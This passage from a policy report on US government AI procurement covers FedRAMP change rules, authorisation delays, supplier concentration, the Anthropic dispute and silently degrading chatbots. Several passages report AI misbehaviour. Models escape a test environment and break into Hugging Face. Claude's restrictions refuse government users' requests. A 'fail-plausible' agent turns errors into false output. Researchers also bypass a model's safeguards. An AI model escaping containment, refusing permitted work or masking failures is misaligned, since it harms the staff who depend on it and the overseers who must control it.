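Even thorough evidence describes a product as it was when someone collected it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its programming interface had passed FedRAMP 20x, the programme's newer and more automated route, at the moderate level. Its most powerful models for agencies then included GPT-5.5. On 9 July the company released GPT-5.6 to the public, and federal customers had it a day later under the existing authorisation, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. By the end of the month, several of the new models were available to all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services. AWS's *OpenAI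 GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced on 24 August that two of the three GPT-5.6 models were also available in Amazon's cloud regions for US government.

OpenAI did not need a new authorisation because FedRAMP certifies the service, not each model inside it. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), providers sort significant changes by type. "Transformative" changes are rare and alter the service's risks. "Adaptive" changes are frequent improvements that add no significant new security risk. FedRAMP lists adding a model to an approved AI service as an example of an adaptive change, provided the model does not expose federal data to new services.

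FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, which documents the older procedure, used the same example but required much more. In draft guidance from May 2025, FedRAMP had already proposed that providers alone decide a change's type and need not consult an assessor about adaptive changes.

| | Old procedure for a new model | Current rules, adaptive change | Current rules, transformative change |
|---|---|---|---|
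| Before the change | Agency official approves the request and the test plan | No notice | Notice 30 business days ahead, final plans 10 days ahead |
| After the change | Assessor tests it; official accepts it or requires a repair or reversal | Notice within 10 business days | Notice within 5 business days of finishing, and again after verification |

OpenAI said in April that it would add features through the notification process. If it treated GPT-5.6 as an adaptive change and finished it on 10 July, a notice to agencies on 24 July would have met the deadline.

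The April checks on the data centres, logins and encryption would still be useful in July if the new model ran behind the same safeguards, but tests of the old model's answers would not. If the benefits agency's caseworkers had checked 400 drafts by GPT-5.5 in May and found the wrong payment in three, the agency could not tell from those results whether GPT-5.6 would make fewer such mistakes or new kinds of mistake. FedRAMP requires the notice to cover customer impact, any new risks and an impact analysis, but not to compare the two models' answers, so the agency itself has to retest the assistant.

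An agency could keep using GPT-5.5 while it repeated its tests for each task, for as long as OpenAI offered that model. If the use was high-impact, OMB's monitoring rules would support delaying the switch. But an agency that gives every employee the new model in its first month has probably not repeated those tests. The problem will recur, because OpenAI's agreement with the government runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028, and the model will likely change several times in that period.

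GPT-5.6 had gone through a separate federal review. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) called it the first American frontier model cleared for release that way. Permission to release a model publicly is not evidence that it will state a claimant's payment correctly.

Because FedRAMP dropped prior approval, a provider can now give federal staff a different model before anyone outside the company has tested it within the approved service. FedRAMP had a serious reason for dropping it. When it proposed the change, FedRAMP called the old requests a "devastating bottleneck" that kept new technology from agencies, and an outdated model can be the worse choice if its successor makes fewer errors. FedRAMP (2026) also said in February that the new process "still requires strict change management".

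### The Army's command-and-control prototype

Scrutiny before wide use can work. In 2025 the US Army was building Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that connects soldiers, sensors and vehicles. Anduril, which leads work on the prototype with Palantir and others, had boasted that a version was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after it won the contract (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

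On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, signed a memorandum that found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'* reports that any authorised user could reach all the data, the platform kept no log of what users did, and several outside companies' applications had severe vulnerabilities. An intruder might therefore have stayed in the system undetected. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk", according to The Sunday Guardian.

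It is unclear what formal permission the prototype held at the time, so the memorandum is not evidence that the Army had given a full ATO to a system with these flaws. It may instead show that an authorising official refused to overlook them.

The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the service had worked with the developer to triage and mitigate the vulnerabilities (Collins, 2025). According to Particle.news, he also said that most of the repairs took days or weeks and that one application still needed work. Anduril called the findings "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that its own platform had no vulnerabilities. These assurances come from the organisations that built or bought the system. If they are right, an assessment's unfavourable findings can go out of date as quickly as its favourable ones.

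The Army later announced, in June 2026, that NGC2 was moving from prototyping to delivery, with Anduril in charge of the shared data layer (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). Soldiers used NGC2 the following month in a large exercise in California (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*).

Chiulli had an advantage over the reviewers of GCC High because the Army was still testing a prototype and could ask for repairs without disrupting a dozen agencies. FedRAMP made its decision on GCC High after the product had spread across the government.

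### The complaint that approval is too slow

Many people who build software for the military would say that they need less scrutiny of this kind. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) states their complaint in the most detail. Katherine Carroll, a Space Force major, wrote it as a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She describes the ATO process as slow and duplicative, and treats the delay itself as a danger.

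Much of the delay comes before anyone examines the system. A team must first find an official with authority over its kind of system, and no public directory lists these officials. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, with different forms and expectations. One official with a handful of staff may be responsible for hundreds of systems. When a second military service wants the same software, its official often asks for different safeguards and paperwork, so the team assembles a new package.

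Carroll uses the phrase "compliance theater" for checklists that are completed without identifying security problems. She blames a shortage of assessors who understand the technology, the threats and the mission. Some assessors ask cloud services for physical hardware documents that don't apply to them, and few can judge an AI model's training data. Overworked officials then treat familiar, complete paperwork as a sign of a sound system. Continuous monitoring should correct their mistakes later, but she finds that agencies rarely achieve it, more than a decade after it became a requirement. This weakens the argument that ongoing authorisation has replaced one-time approval.

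Approval rules affect resilience because a service that cannot install fixes promptly is less able to recover and adapt, even if its paperwork is in order. In Carroll's invented example, a team with an approved drone system has fixes ready but no clear rule on which changes need review. It can install them and ask forgiveness later, or leave soldiers with the faulty version for months. Carroll also quotes an Amazon employee who says that long approvals delay more secure designs in the company's government clouds.

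Carroll's most alarming evidence comes from a podcast remark by a former intelligence officer, who said that critical fixes "were sitting on the shelf" awaiting approval and believed software was the reason civilians had died. Carroll gives no date, system or incident that would let a reader check whether a particular fix would have saved anyone.

The evidence on timing is also limited, as she acknowledges. She searched public and internal government sources for figures on how long approvals take and found none. She cites one security firm's survey of 20 projects, in which timelines ran up to 36 months and more than half the teams lost time waiting for access to official portals. The survey shows that long delays occur, but not how common they are across government.

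### Whether the complaints conflict

The GCC High case supports both criticisms. FedRAMP took four years and eight months to decide, and its reviewers still could not say how most of the product protected its data. The delay weakened the decision because agencies and defence contractors adopted GCC High in the meantime, many of them reassured by the Justice Department's authorisation. Each new customer made it harder to refuse, and a quick refusal in 2020 would have hurt far fewer people.

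Dudley, Burke and Carroll therefore describe different faults in one process. An agency can spend years collecting documents without running the test that would expose a weakness. It would move faster and learn more if it dropped the least informative paperwork and spent the time on tests.

The main disagreement is over how far one official should rely on another's approval. Carroll proposes that a valid authorization to operate (ATO) from any military or intelligence official should let the whole military field a system, if the system belongs to a defined class and meets published critical safeguards. She would exclude the most sensitive systems, such as nuclear command, and continuously test the rest with automated attacks. Microsoft's GCC High shows the risk of relying on another agency's approval, because other agencies took the Justice Department's decision as a sign that the product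 met federal standards while FedRAMP's reviewers were finding that they could not establish this. Carroll's automated attacks might have exposed some of the faults, but only if Microsoft had given the testers more access than it gave the reviewers.

There is less need to choose when the change is a repair. FedRAMP tells providers not to send formal notices for routine patches, and in an emergency it lets them make even a transformative change and supply the paperwork afterwards. So an urgent fix to a certified cloud service should not have to wait for an official's signature. But Carroll's strongest examples come from military systems, many of them classified or running outside the cloud, and these rules do not apply to them.

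A new model is harder to classify because it may fix faults in the old one but can also change every answer the service gives. FedRAMP groups it with changes such as swapping one managed database for another. Agencies could accept security patches immediately but require a new model to be tested against their own cases before staff rely on it.

### Automated evidence and fast repairs

FedRAMP 20x most directly addresses the problem of outdated evidence. Providers must verify the state of their machine-based systems at least once every three days, so agencies don't have to rely on a year-old description. Frequent checks might also have exposed Microsoft's slow repairs sooner than years of argument about diagrams did.

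They would have been less likely to reveal the engineers in China, because a scan of servers doesn't show who maintains them unless someone has set it up to check. Automation also doesn't change who pays the assessor, and it does little to help Carroll's drone team, because 20x covers only unclassified cloud services.

FedRAMP's director, Waterman, has put more weight on speed. At a conference in Washington on 23 July 2026, he said of companies that claim to lack the resources to deal with a known, exploitable, internet-exposed flaw within days: "I don't want you in the federal marketplace" (quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out*, 2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had loosened the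 models' safeguards for the test. Waterman took the incident as proof that attacks now move faster than human security teams can.

Waterman announced no new enforcement that day, but deadlines were already coming. Providers must start reducing the risk from the most serious flaws of this kind within two or four days, depending on the potential impact. They may first contain the flaw, for example by blocking internet access to it, and repair it fully later. In a June notice, FedRAMP (2026) called the monthly scans that most older certified services relied on "insufficient". It made the new rules compulsory from 7 December 2026, about six months earlier than planned, and said it would revoke the certification of any service not following them after 7 March 2027.

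For certified cloud services, this partly addresses both complaints. Suppliers must fix security holes promptly to stay approved, and slow repair was one of the faults FedRAMP's team found in GCC High. But an agency still learns only that its supplier fixes those holes quickly.

The threat of revocation also has to be believable. When Waterman was director, FedRAMP authorised GCC High partly because a refusal would have affected agencies that already used it. FedRAMP will face the same choice if a service that many agencies depend on misses the March deadline.

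## Losing the model, the supplier or the cloud

If FedRAMP revoked the certification of a widely used AI service, every agency relying on it would have to find a replacement at about the same time. Agencies faced a similar problem twice in 2026, when they lost access to models made by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. In February the president ordered them to stop using Anthropic's products. In June an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers. Neither loss began with a technical fault, so an engineer's usual estimate of downtime would not have predicted either. That estimate is still the best place to start, because it shows when a second supplier helps.

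### How a chain of components fails

When a caseworker asks the benefits assistant for a draft, the request passes through a login service, a web page and a search index before it reaches the model. If any of these four parts is down, the caseworker gets no draft. Engineers describe such a dependency chain by the availability of each part, which is the share of time it works.

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose the login service, the web page and the index are each available 99.9% of the time, and the model service 99.5%. If they fail independently of one another, the availability of the whole chain is the product of the four:

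0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.995 ≈ 0.992

Caseworkers lose the assistant for about 70 of the 8,760 hours in a year. The model service accounts for about 44 of those hours and the other three components for about 26.

Now suppose the agency signs up a second model supplier, also available 99.5% of the time, and installs software that switches to it when the first one fails. The switch succeeds nine times in ten. If the two suppliers fail independently, the caseworkers have a working model for this share of the time:

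0.995 + (0.005 × 0.9 × 0.995) ≈ 0.9995

The yearly loss falls to about 31 hours. A third supplier would hardly reduce it further, because the login service, web page and index together still account for 26 of those hours.

Most of the gain disappears if the suppliers are not independent. Both may rent their computers from the same cloud company, perhaps in the same region. If faults in that cloud cause half of each supplier's downtime, both are down during those hours and the software has nothing to switch to.

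| Arrangement | Availability | Hours lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| One model supplier | 99.2% | 70 |
| Two independent suppliers | 99.6% | 31 |
| Two suppliers, half of their downtime from a shared cloud | 99.4% | 50 |
| Two suppliers, all of their downtime from a shared cloud | 99.2% | 70 |

A yearly total doesn't show how long each outage lasts. Seventy separate one-hour outages would barely delay a hardship letter that has ten working days to go out, but a three-day outage in the busiest month might delay it seriously unless caseworkers could write the letters by hand. The calculation also covers only the kinds of fault already in a supplier's record. Two years of 99.5% availability don't show how likely the supplier is to go out of business or be banned by a government.

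### Substitutability and concentration

Substitutability is how quickly and completely an agency can replace one component with another. The nine-in-ten figure measures only whether the switch works. The benefits agency would also want to know whether the second model drafts hardship letters as well as the first, and whether an official has authorised it to read case files.

Concentration is the dependence of many services on the same few suppliers. An agency can be exposed to it even with a good substitute. If ten agencies name the same second supplier in their contingency plans, and that supplier has spare capacity for only three, seven of the plans will fail if all ten agencies need it at once. An official who reads only one agency's authorisation package can't notice this, because each plan looks sound by itself.

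### The order of 27 February

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the government turned against Claude while its approvals were in order. According to the order, Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and GSA and the Defense Department had authorised Claude at FedRAMP High and at Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025.

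In autumn 2025 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI made possible. The department held that the government and the law should set the limits on military operations. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that no supplier would have a veto over the department, and gave it until 5 pm on 27 February to agree.

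At 3:47 pm that day President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk. He added that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported this last part. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the court that military contractors could use Claude in work for other customers, and even as a tool for writing software for a military system. Until then, contractors had only the broader wording to plan from.

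Many civilian agencies did not wait six months. The table draws on the court's order and on FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*.

| Agency | Use of Claude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding by about 100 engineers | Moved to OpenAI's and Google's tools "easily", a spokesman said |
| State | StateChat, an internal chatbot | Switched to another model |
| Office of Personnel Management | Early trial of drafting and summarising | Stopped at once; expected no effect on its work |
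| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Chatbot for staff | Disabled it, then began planning for alternatives |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned | Had no clear alternative model |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Projects that used Claude | Paused work that it was funding |

These agencies lost staff tools and paused projects. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a public service stopped, and several of the uses were too new for anyone to depend on them. The episode is therefore better evidence of how agencies replace a model than of how much harm losing one can do.

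The State Department quickly replaced the model behind its chatbot, StateChat, but the new model was not a full substitute. Thousands of staff use StateChat to summarise, draft and translate. A person with direct knowledge of the system told FedScoop that the order vindicated the department's choice to build it on several models. The department switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called outdated. TechRadar's *'Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available'* reported that an internal document obtained by Nextgov/FCW warned that the chatbot's information now reached only to May 2024.

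An official who pasted in a cable for translation may have noticed little, because the cable contained everything the model needed. An official who asked for background on a foreign government that took office in 2025 would have received a much worse answer. The switch counts as a complete success in the availability calculation. StateChat also relies on software from Palantir, and having several models would not help if that software failed.

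Agencies also had trouble knowing where they used Claude. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found Claude or Anthropic in about half, which it thought was almost certainly an undercount. Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed a tool for reviewing possible cyber incidents under the name of its supplier, Andesite AI, which reached Claude through Amazon's cloud, so a search of the department's contracts for Anthropic could have missed it. At HHS, the AI office cut off staff access first and asked each division to identify its dependencies afterwards, whereas under the British PRA's method, firms map their dependencies before anything fails.

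Low prices had encouraged agencies to use the same suppliers. Under GSA's OneGov scheme, several AI companies offered their services to agencies for $1 a year. GSA ended Anthropic's deal on the day of the order, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*. State, Treasury and HHS turned to OpenAI, and Treasury and HHS also turned to Google. Each choice was reasonable, but together they left the government dependent on fewer companies.

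### Removal and return

The Department of War planned a slower exit. On 5 March its chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic's lawyers argued that the department had contradicted itself, because it had called Claude a risk and banned contractors from using it while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. The department could answer that removing a tool overnight, during a military conflict, might do more harm than leaving it in place for a while. Hegseth had said he wanted a seamless transition.

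GSA was faster both to remove Anthropic and to restore it. On 27 February it removed Anthropic from USAi.gov, where agencies try AI models for free, and from the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the president's and Hegseth's orders while the case continued. On 3 April GSA withdrew its announcement and made the models available again, five weeks after removing them.

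Agencies were allowed to use Claude again, but one of Anthropic's partners had already replaced it with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The injunction did not stop the Department of War from lawfully choosing other suppliers. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second. It is unclear how much of the removal the department had completed when the 180 days ran out.

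### Whether a supplier could alter the model

The department also made a continuity argument for removing Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote on 2 March that the company could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

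Anthropic responded with evidence about how the military's copies work, and Lin's order records that the government did not rebut it. Once the company hands a model over to the department or a contractor, it cannot access the model, change it, switch it off or see what users type. A model in use does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it in operations.

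The government then focused on the next version of the model, arguing that Anthropic could poison it before delivery, whatever the contract said. Testing reduces this risk but cannot remove it, since testers can try only a sample of the situations in which soldiers will use the model. This is true of any company's model, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" systems. Its remaining objection was that it no longer trusted Anthropic because of the company's conduct during the negotiations and in the press.

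A fixed model can also fail its users without any interference. The appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had requests refused in 2025 because they were using the commercial version of Claude. Lin found no sign that they were unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem, but a refusal that delays a health researcher by a day could do far more harm to a military unit. The appeals court's majority wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail (quoted in New York Post, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

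Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a similar case for the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a tool the military depends on. Anthropic defended its restriction on autonomous weapons by citing the danger of mistakes in the field, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Both sides thought an unreliable model could endanger an operation, but they disagreed about who should decide when a model was reliable enough.

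### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a fair hearing. The first of the two laws concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In her reading, it does not cover a supplier that openly insists on particular contract terms.

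On 25 September the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the department under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law defines supply chain risks to include acts that "manipulate" a system so as to "deny" its operation. The majority found that neither word implies bad intent, so the department could exclude Anthropic for its actions, whatever Anthropic's reasons. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that ordinary licence terms could now make any contractor a supply chain risk. CCIA, a trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, but the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, raised the same concern. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply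 chain risk* (2026).

Both rulings can stand for now because they interpret different laws, but they conflict on the facts. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court found that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

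In the meantime, civilian agencies may use Claude, but the military's exclusion remains. A contractor that serves both may need two versions of the same product. Whoever wins, an agency planning for next year needs to know how long it would take to leave Claude or return to it, because civilian agencies lost Claude on GSA's platforms and got it back five weeks later.

### The June suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, at 5:23 on a Friday afternoon according to the newsletter *AI #173*, the US government imposed export controls that immediately barred foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's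 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Officials also complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had not taken the matter seriously enough. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argued that the cut-off would not help, because the danger came from the general growth of AI capabilities and not from one model.

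Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The suspension of Fable 5 had lasted more than 430 hours. A service that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year, so it would take roughly ten years to accumulate that much downtime.

Losing Fable 5 caused little disruption because the model had been public for only three days. Few agencies can have built anything essential on it, and most customers could go back to whatever they had used on 8 June. If the order had come a year later, agencies might have had to replace the model in dozens of services over a weekend.

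The restored service was also slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the new classifier interrupted harmless coding and debugging work more often than the old one, and passed the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. An agency that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to repeat some of those tests in July. Customers who bought the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud may have waited longer, because Anthropic restored its own platforms first.

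On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could no longer use Mythos 5. Defense One ran the same report as *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The two headlines suggest different causes, and it is unclear whether the export order, the older dispute or both caused the loss of access. It is also unclear how much the NSA had come to rely on the model, since news reports had described it deploying an earlier Mythos model as recently as April.

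*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an open letter on the episode, argued that it was pushing businesses and states to look for AI that nobody else can shut off. An agency can partly achieve this by downloading a model whose developer has published it and running it on its own servers. The agency then no longer depends on the supplier, and perhaps not on a cloud provider either, but it does depend on its own hardware and staff, which can also fail. Such a model would have kept working through an order like June's. It would not have helped in February, when the government told its own staff to remove the military's copies of Claude, which Anthropic already had no way to switch off.

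Governments outside the United States that use American suppliers also depend on US export policy. A British ministry could hire two American suppliers on separate clouds and still lose both to a single US export order. In the availability calculation, this shared exposure has the same effect as a shared cloud.

### The outages of November 2026

Technical failures caused outages at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA between 11 and 17 November 2026, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack.

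Two of the five hit federal agencies, but neither was attributed to the failure of an AI system. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on hurried patching, as organisations raced to repair flaws that AI had found. Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI. An agency whose staff reach their AI assistant through Microsoft 365 could still have lost the assistant that week, though this is an inference and not a reported case. A second model supplier would not have helped, because the model would have been working normally.

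The availability calculation suits these outages much better than it suits the orders of February and June. In November, engineers could work on restoring the systems. After the two orders, the models still worked, and an agency's engineers could only install something else and wait for a court or an official to change the decision.

The NSA's outage also complicates the argument for fast repairs. A provider that rushes out a patch to meet FedRAMP's new deadlines can break the service it is trying to protect. Two model suppliers on separate clouds may still run the same operating system, install the same faulty patch on the same day and fail together. An agency could ask them to stagger their patches, but then one would stay exposed to attackers for longer.

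## Answers that go wrong while the service stays up

The outages of November 2026 were easy to notice because systems stopped and aircraft stayed on the ground. An AI system can also fail through silent degradation, becoming less accurate while still answering within seconds. If the benefits assistant starts quoting the wrong payment in its drafts, the availability calculation still counts every one of those drafts as uptime.

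Shelby compares wrong answers from a running service to grey failure, the engineers' term for when a component only partly fails, and thinks AI makes such failures normal. Shelby gives no figures for how often they happen, but they could happen in several ways.

### How correctness falls while uptime holds

Any of these changes could make the benefits assistant less accurate without slowing it down:

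- The inputs change. A large factory closes, and the agency starts to receive letters from people who have lost a job and a disability allowance in the same week. Such letters were rare when the developers tested the assistant, and it handles them badly.
- The supplier updates the model. The new version may be better on average but worse at one kind of letter. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, lists regressions of this sort among the problems of running language models in production.
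- The reference documents go stale. Payment rates rise in April, the search index still holds last year's table, and the assistant quotes the old table faithfully.
- The outputs vary more. The same letter can produce a correct draft on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday. If a change of settings makes this more common, a tester who tries each letter only once may not notice.

In all four cases the server keeps replying. Monitoring tools usually count a request as a success if the reply arrives properly over HTTP, as *FailureAtlas* (2026) points out, even if the reply is wrong.

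Sometimes a component does break, and the model's output hides the failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents eight weeks of incidents in one continuously running AI agent, and uses the term "fail-plausible" for a system that turns an internal error into coherent, false output. No alarm went off and every test passed. In the benefits agency, if the search index failed to return a claimant's file, an ordinary program would display an error message, but the model might write a fluent letter without the file. The evidence comes from a single system, so it shows that this can happen but gives little indication of how often.

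### Degraded, or never accurate enough

As with the tax authority's rebate system, an uptime check does not show whether the benefits assistant's errors began at launch or later. If the assistant has degraded, the agency can look for what changed and perhaps reverse it. If it was always this bad, the agency should not have launched it and has no better version to restore.

To tell the two apart, an agency needs a baseline error rate, measured before launch in a way it can repeat. If it found errors in 2% of drafts in May and finds them in 6% in November, it knows that something has changed. Without the May figure, it can't tell whether to call the supplier or withdraw the assistant.

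### Clinical chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) runs hospitals and clinics for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Its clinicians can use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician enters clinical details and an instruction, and may copy the output into the patient's record.

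In its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in January, the VA Office of Inspector General warned of a potential risk to patients. VHA had authorised the two generative AI tools under review for use with patient health information. The Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) had also stated, in its compliance plan for an earlier OMB memorandum on AI, that its authority to operate (ATO) policies still applied. The inspector general did not discuss the terms of either tool's ATO, and its concern was what happened after approval. VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI, and the officials who introduced the tools had not coordinated with VHA's National Center for Patient Safety.

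The VA Office of Inspector General published its final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), in June. VHA staff report medical errors and near misses through a system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. The search would probably have missed problems caused by the tools even if they had occurred, because the system had no AI category in its list of causes, records written with a chat tool's help were not marked, and a safety manager might file an incident under the patient's outcome without knowing that AI was involved.

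The inspectors cited research on AI-written clinical documentation by Elham Asgari and colleagues, who found a hallucination rate of 1.5% and judged that 44% of the hallucinations might affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information. These figures are not VA's error rate, which nobody knew.

VA had applied stricter rules to a similar product, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. It classed the scribe as high-impact under OMB's policy, so the scribe needed testing before use and monitoring afterwards. VA also classes its public website chatbot as high-impact, according to Air Force Times. It did not class the two staff chat tools that way, although 79 of the 135 prompts that staff had shared in one internal app were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. VA's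 AI leaders compared the tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools compose new text rather than find existing pages.

In response to the January memorandum, a VA official said that clinicians "only use AI as a support tool" and that the appropriate staff always make the decisions about care, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). This is only a partial answer, because a doctor who reads a draft soon after the appointment may well spot an invented symptom but can more easily overlook a missing one. Even if doctors corrected every error, the department would not know whether they were correcting more this month than last.

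VA conceded more in its formal reply in May, when the under secretary for health accepted two of the inspector general's recommendations and a third "in principle". He promised guidance on clinical use, performance checks before deployment, continuing monitoring and a way to report AI-related incidents, all by a target date of April 2027. VA officials could fairly say they had been following instructions. One told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", and OMB does tell agencies in its memorandum to remove unnecessary bureaucracy.

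The inspector general reported no injured patient and no measured decline in either tool, but the case shows an approved system in which degradation could have gone unseen. Neither tool could search the web at the time of the review. VHA has since enabled web search for Copilot Chat, which may have made its answers more or less accurate, but VA has no earlier count of errors to compare them with.

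### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In autumn 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to tell business owners about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's cloud service and was part of an online project called MyCity. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

A city chatbot needs no federal ATO, but New York has its own security review. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, told council members in September 2024 that the city's Cyber Command examines the security of applications during development and that outside partners validate it (citymeetings.nyc's *Chief Technology Officer explains encryption and identity protection measures* (2024)). His testimony concerned MyCity but described the general process, so it is only indirect evidence that this chatbot passed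 the review. He also said that the city had built the chatbot in a closed environment to protect users' information. Before launch, he said, staff had tested it substantially in-house, and members of the public had tried it and commented on its look and feel (citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024)). None of these steps would have measured how often the chatbot's answers were wrong.

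In March 2024 reporters found that many of the answers from New York City's AI chatbot were wrong. The chatbot told employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips, and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported that it also said it was legal to fire someone for complaining about sexual harassment. It told a user that a restaurant could still serve cheese that a rodent had nibbled.

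Two of the errors show the difference between a system that has degraded and one that was never accurate enough. The chatbot gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New York City defends AI chatbot*. That would have been correct when the city launched the chatbot, but the wage rose to $16 in 2024. The chatbot also said that shops could refuse cash, which was wrong from launch because the city had outlawed the practice in 2020.

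Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, arguing that technology improves when people use it and find the faults. Real users do find faults that testers miss, but these users were asking because they didn't know the rules, so they would have had trouble noticing a wrong answer and could break the law by following one. The city added stronger disclaimers and improved some of the answers. In October 2024 an official from its technology office told a council member that errors had fallen, but could not say by how much (citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024)).

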